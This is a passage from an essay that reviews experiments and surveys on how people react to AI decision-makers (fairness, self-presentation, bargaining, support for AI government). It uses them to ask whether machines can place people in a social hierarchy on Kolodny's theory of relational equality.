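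In 2020, David Newman, Nathanael Fast and Derek Harmon compared reactions to identical personnel decisions made by algorithms and by people. They ran four laboratory experiments with 798 people and a randomised experiment with 1,654 people in an organisation. Participants thought a decision less fair if an algorithm had made it, because they assumed that the algorithm had left out qualities and circumstances that are hard to quantify. This is mostly a worry about accuracy, and an AI that could read a whole personnel file and interview the employee might remove it.

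People want more from a decision than accuracy. In *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, Wielinga and Buijsman (2024) discuss a 2019 experiment by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues in which an algorithm divided goods among the members of a group. Explaining how the algorithm worked did not make it seem fairer. Letting the members discuss and change the result did make it seem fairer, even though 80 per cent of the groups changed nothing. Perhaps the members valued having a say, as Kolodny's emphasis on equal influence would lead us to expect. But Wielinga and Buijsman admit that the members may simply have found out that no other division was better.

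Wielinga and Buijsman also draw on the idea that people learn from respectful treatment by a judge or other authority that their community values them. It's unclear whether they can learn this from software, however polite it is. The Max Planck Society's *How cultural factors shape perceptions of AI in the workplace* cites research from 2024 in which people reacted especially badly to AI in the parts of management that call for empathetic listening or respectful behaviour. One explanation is that they thought AI would be bad at these things. Another is that they thought a company that uses a machine to listen to its workers must care little about what they say. Better software would not resolve this second complaint, because it is about the company's managers.

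People also present themselves differently when they expect an AI to assess them. In the main study of *AI assessment changes human behavior*, 2,321 participants ranked their own qualities for an assessor, knowing that the ten best performers would join a pool of research participants. Those who expected an AI assessor presented themselves as more analytical, and less intuitive and emotional, than those who expected a human. A third group also expected AI but first had to write down why they might be wrong about what it assesses well, which weakened this tendency.

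Tailoring oneself to an AI assessor looks like a mild version of the pandering to a superintelligence that Sparrow predicted. But applicants also tailor themselves to human interviewers. If a short writing exercise can change what applicants do, they are probably guessing what the assessor rewards, as a student does before an exam, and need not feel any humility towards it.

Workers can care just as much about what humans will think of their dealings with AI. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) describes an experiment in which 449 online workers sorted images with AI recommendations, hoping that a human evaluator would extend their contracts. About two thirds of them knew that the evaluator could see how much they relied on the AI. These workers followed the recommendations less often than the rest, and sorted the images less accurately as a result. They feared that the evaluator would take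 reliance on AI as a sign that they were unsure of their own judgement.

### Seeing a machine do better

One response to being outperformed is to decide that the ability in question was never important. In 2023, Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin found that people who had just read about advances in AI gave more weight to qualities they thought AI lacked, such as personality and morality, when asked what is essential to being human.

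PsyPost's *Fears about AI push workers to embrace creativity over coding* describes experiments in which some participants read about automation and others about competition from foreign workers. Those who read about automation were more likely to mention creative skills in an imaginary job application. Science and engineering students who had read about it also tended to choose training in creativity over technical courses. The comparison suggests that the threat of losing one's job to a machine has an effect that the threat of losing it to another person does not.

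People may not be able to count on remaining better than AI at creative work. In *Creative destruction* (2026), an AI beat both amateurs and professionals at designing games. The experimenters also chose at random whether and when each designer would watch the AI make a game. After watching, people made games that players found more fun, more creative and more polished. Players were willing to pay only 0.11 standard deviations more for them, which could easily be chance. The researchers also found evidence, which they call only suggestive, that designers took less pride in their work.

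The designers learned from the AI, as professional Go players did after AlphaGo, and may have enjoyed their own success less. But the experiment compares designers who had watched an AI with designers who had not watched one yet. Watching a brilliant human designer might have taught them as much and reduced their enjoyment more.

Milena Nikolova's survey experiment examined effort instead of pride. Crediting work to AI made the task seem slightly less meaningful to participants and made them 13 per cent less likely to offer a slogan of their own. They may have felt outclassed, or they may have thought that nobody needed another slogan. Only the first explanation would have much to do with rank, and it would concern esteem for just one ability.

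### Treating people worse because an AI answers for them

Machines may also affect how much regard people give one another. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, 3,552 people played games for money in which either another person or ChatGPT, acting for that person, made the other side's decisions. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and if the other side refuses, neither gets anything. Average offers fell from 0.98 to 0.91 on the experimenters' scale when ChatGPT would respond to them, a drop of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Participants also expected the other side to be less kind.

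When a participant makes a low offer to the AI, the person it represents loses money and the AI loses nothing. Across the games, participants were least generous and cooperative when that person had deliberately handed the decision over, perhaps because they took this as a slight. But they were also less generous and cooperative when the AI had been personalised to reflect the person's preferences. The researchers found no such effect when participants did not know whether they were facing a person or an AI.

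Suppose that well-off tenants negotiate their rents through human agents, while poorer tenants can afford only an AI. If landlords behave like the participants, the poorer tenants will get worse offers merely because an AI represents them. That would be an unmerited difference in regard between natural persons, and Kolodny could object to it even if every tenant thought the AI was an excellent negotiator.

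### How many people would accept AI government

The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, recently surveyed 1,103 people in 69 countries about AI and democracy. One question asked them to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans and to say what it should still never do. Of those who answered, 65.8 per cent said it should never decide "the rules everyone lives under", and 70.6 per cent said it should never set a criminal sentence. Yet 36.6 per cent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. Zarinah Agnew, the organisation's research director, had earlier reported a figure of 37 per cent.

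These answers are compatible, since someone can believe that her sister would manage her money better than she does and still not want her sister to manage it. The survey recruited people online, two-thirds of them were under 35, and the organisation says it is not a nationally representative poll. The World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019) reports an older survey, in which a quarter of 2,500 people in seven European countries said they would prefer AI to make policy decisions instead of politicians. The two surveys differ too much in their questions and countries to show a trend.

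The most informative question here is how respondents would most like their community to make decisions, because the options included a human deciding for them as well as an AI. Of the respondents, 3.7 per cent chose the AI and 8.4 per cent chose the human. About half wanted an AI to help them understand the issues while they made the decisions themselves. Most people who rejected rule by an AI therefore also rejected rule by a human, which suggests that they cared more about keeping the decision than about who would take it from them.

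Many participants also endorsed the explanation that humans should decide because the decisions affect them and not the AI. This is a reason to exclude anyone with nothing at stake, including a wise foreigner, and it doesn't imply that an AI ruler would be above anybody. It also implies that an AI would be a better candidate for office if it were a person and had to live with the rules it made, whereas on Kolodny's theory only an AI that was a person could make its subjects inferior to it.

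People seem more willing to let AI into narrower roles. *Who lets AI take over?* (Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 30,994 people in 35 countries. According to Neuroscience News, 45 per cent would trust AI as their doctor. We would expect this if people cared about Kolodny's tempering factors, since a patient can usually ignore a doctor's advice or find another doctor. We would also expect it if they just thought AI was better at medicine than at politics.

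### Whether people must notice their inferiority

How much these findings matter depends on whether someone can be inferior without noticing. Pettit reads Kolodny as denying that this is possible. On this reading, subordination is "essentially subjective", so power that nobody notices doesn't put one person beneath another. Pettit infers that the weaker party could end her subordination by refusing to submit.

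Valliere reads the same part of Kolodny's book differently, as suggesting that it may be enough for the stronger party to exercise her power. That would explain why Kolodny thinks people could object to power that nobody had known about, though Kolodny calls this an exotic possibility.

Kolodny's case supports Valliere. Pettit says only that the stronger party "presumably" exercises her power in a way that the weaker one registers, and this seems to be his own assumption. The case is also less far-fetched than it used to be. If an engineer changes one number in a pay formula and thirty thousand couriers earn less, she may not know whom she has affected, and they may blame a slow month. It would be strange if their ignorance protected their standing. Perhaps the best interpretation is that greater power can become superiority through fear and deference, but also through regular use.

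The experiments mean different things on the two readings:

| Result | If people must register their inferiority | If they need not |
|---|---|---|
| Losing one's job to a robot hurts self-worth less than losing it to a person | The worker may feel beneath fewer people, though she may still defer to the boss | Her rank is the same either way, because the boss has the same power |
| Applicants present themselves differently to AI | Possible evidence that they submit to the employer who uses it | The employer had power over them before they adapted |
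| A chance to change an algorithm's decision makes it seem fairer | Feeling less need to defer could itself raise people's standing | Having the chance raises their standing, whatever they feel |
| People make lower offers when an AI acts for someone | The person represented is worse placed only if somebody registers the difference | She is worse placed even if nobody ever compares the offers |
| Most people reject AI rule-makers | A refusal to submit might prevent inferiority to whoever controls the AI | Refusal helps only if it changes who has power |

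Both readings restrict superiors to natural persons, so a result of this kind can't make a machine a superior on either. Such results could still count against the restriction if people responded to machines exactly as they respond to human superiors, but so far they mostly don't. They compare themselves with machines less, and much of what they report wanting is accuracy or a say in the decision.

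### Whether feeling demeaned by a machine is a mistake

Some people do feel demeaned, however, and one could say that they are mistaken, as a man would be if he felt insulted when a ticket machine rejected his coins. If an AI without moral status has no respect to withhold, someone who feels that it looks down on her is making the same kind of mistake, and a survey that found many people who felt this way would show only that the mistake is common.

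An obvious reply is that social facts, unlike facts about ticket machines, can depend on people's attitudes. A banknote is worth ten pounds because people treat it as worth ten pounds, so nobody who accepts one is mistaken. Rank may work the same way. If hierarchies consist of shared norms of valuing, as van Wietmarschen thinks, then they consist partly of attitudes. According to Valliere, van Wietmarschen also argues that very different hierarchies arouse similar feelings, since people are proud when they rise and humiliated when they fall. If everyone in an office felt humbled by its AI and expected the others to feel the same, it would be odd to tell each of them that there was no ranking.

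Most of these experiments measure what people feel individually, in front of a screen. A shared ranking also depends on what people expect of one another, just as a scrap of paper isn't money, however many people privately believe it is worth ten pounds, unless they expect others to accept it. To find out whether such a ranking exists, an experimenter would also have to ask participants what they think other people expect of them. The study of online workers comes closest, since its participants acted on how they thought an evaluator would judge them. But the ranking they feared was among human workers, with those who relied on AI placed lower.

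Shared submission also doesn't create a superior where none exists, as the example of the farmers who knelt to an imaginary rain god shows, but it can rank people against one another. If an office came to treat those who check the AI's work as its servants, and those who give it instructions as its masters, the checkers would be beneath their colleagues. They would be right to feel demeaned, and mistaken only in feeling that they were beneath the AI as well.

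Someone who feels belittled by a machine may be mistaken about the source of the slight but still be responding to a real one. Suppose a job applicant records her answers for an AI interviewer and feels belittled. The AI has no opinion of her, but the employer may have interviewed graduates of better-known universities in person. An experiment could test for this by giving two groups the same AI interview, telling one group that every applicant gets it and the other that favoured applicants meet a manager instead. Both groups should feel equally belittled if people mind the machine itself, but the second should feel far more belittled if they mind being ranked below other people.
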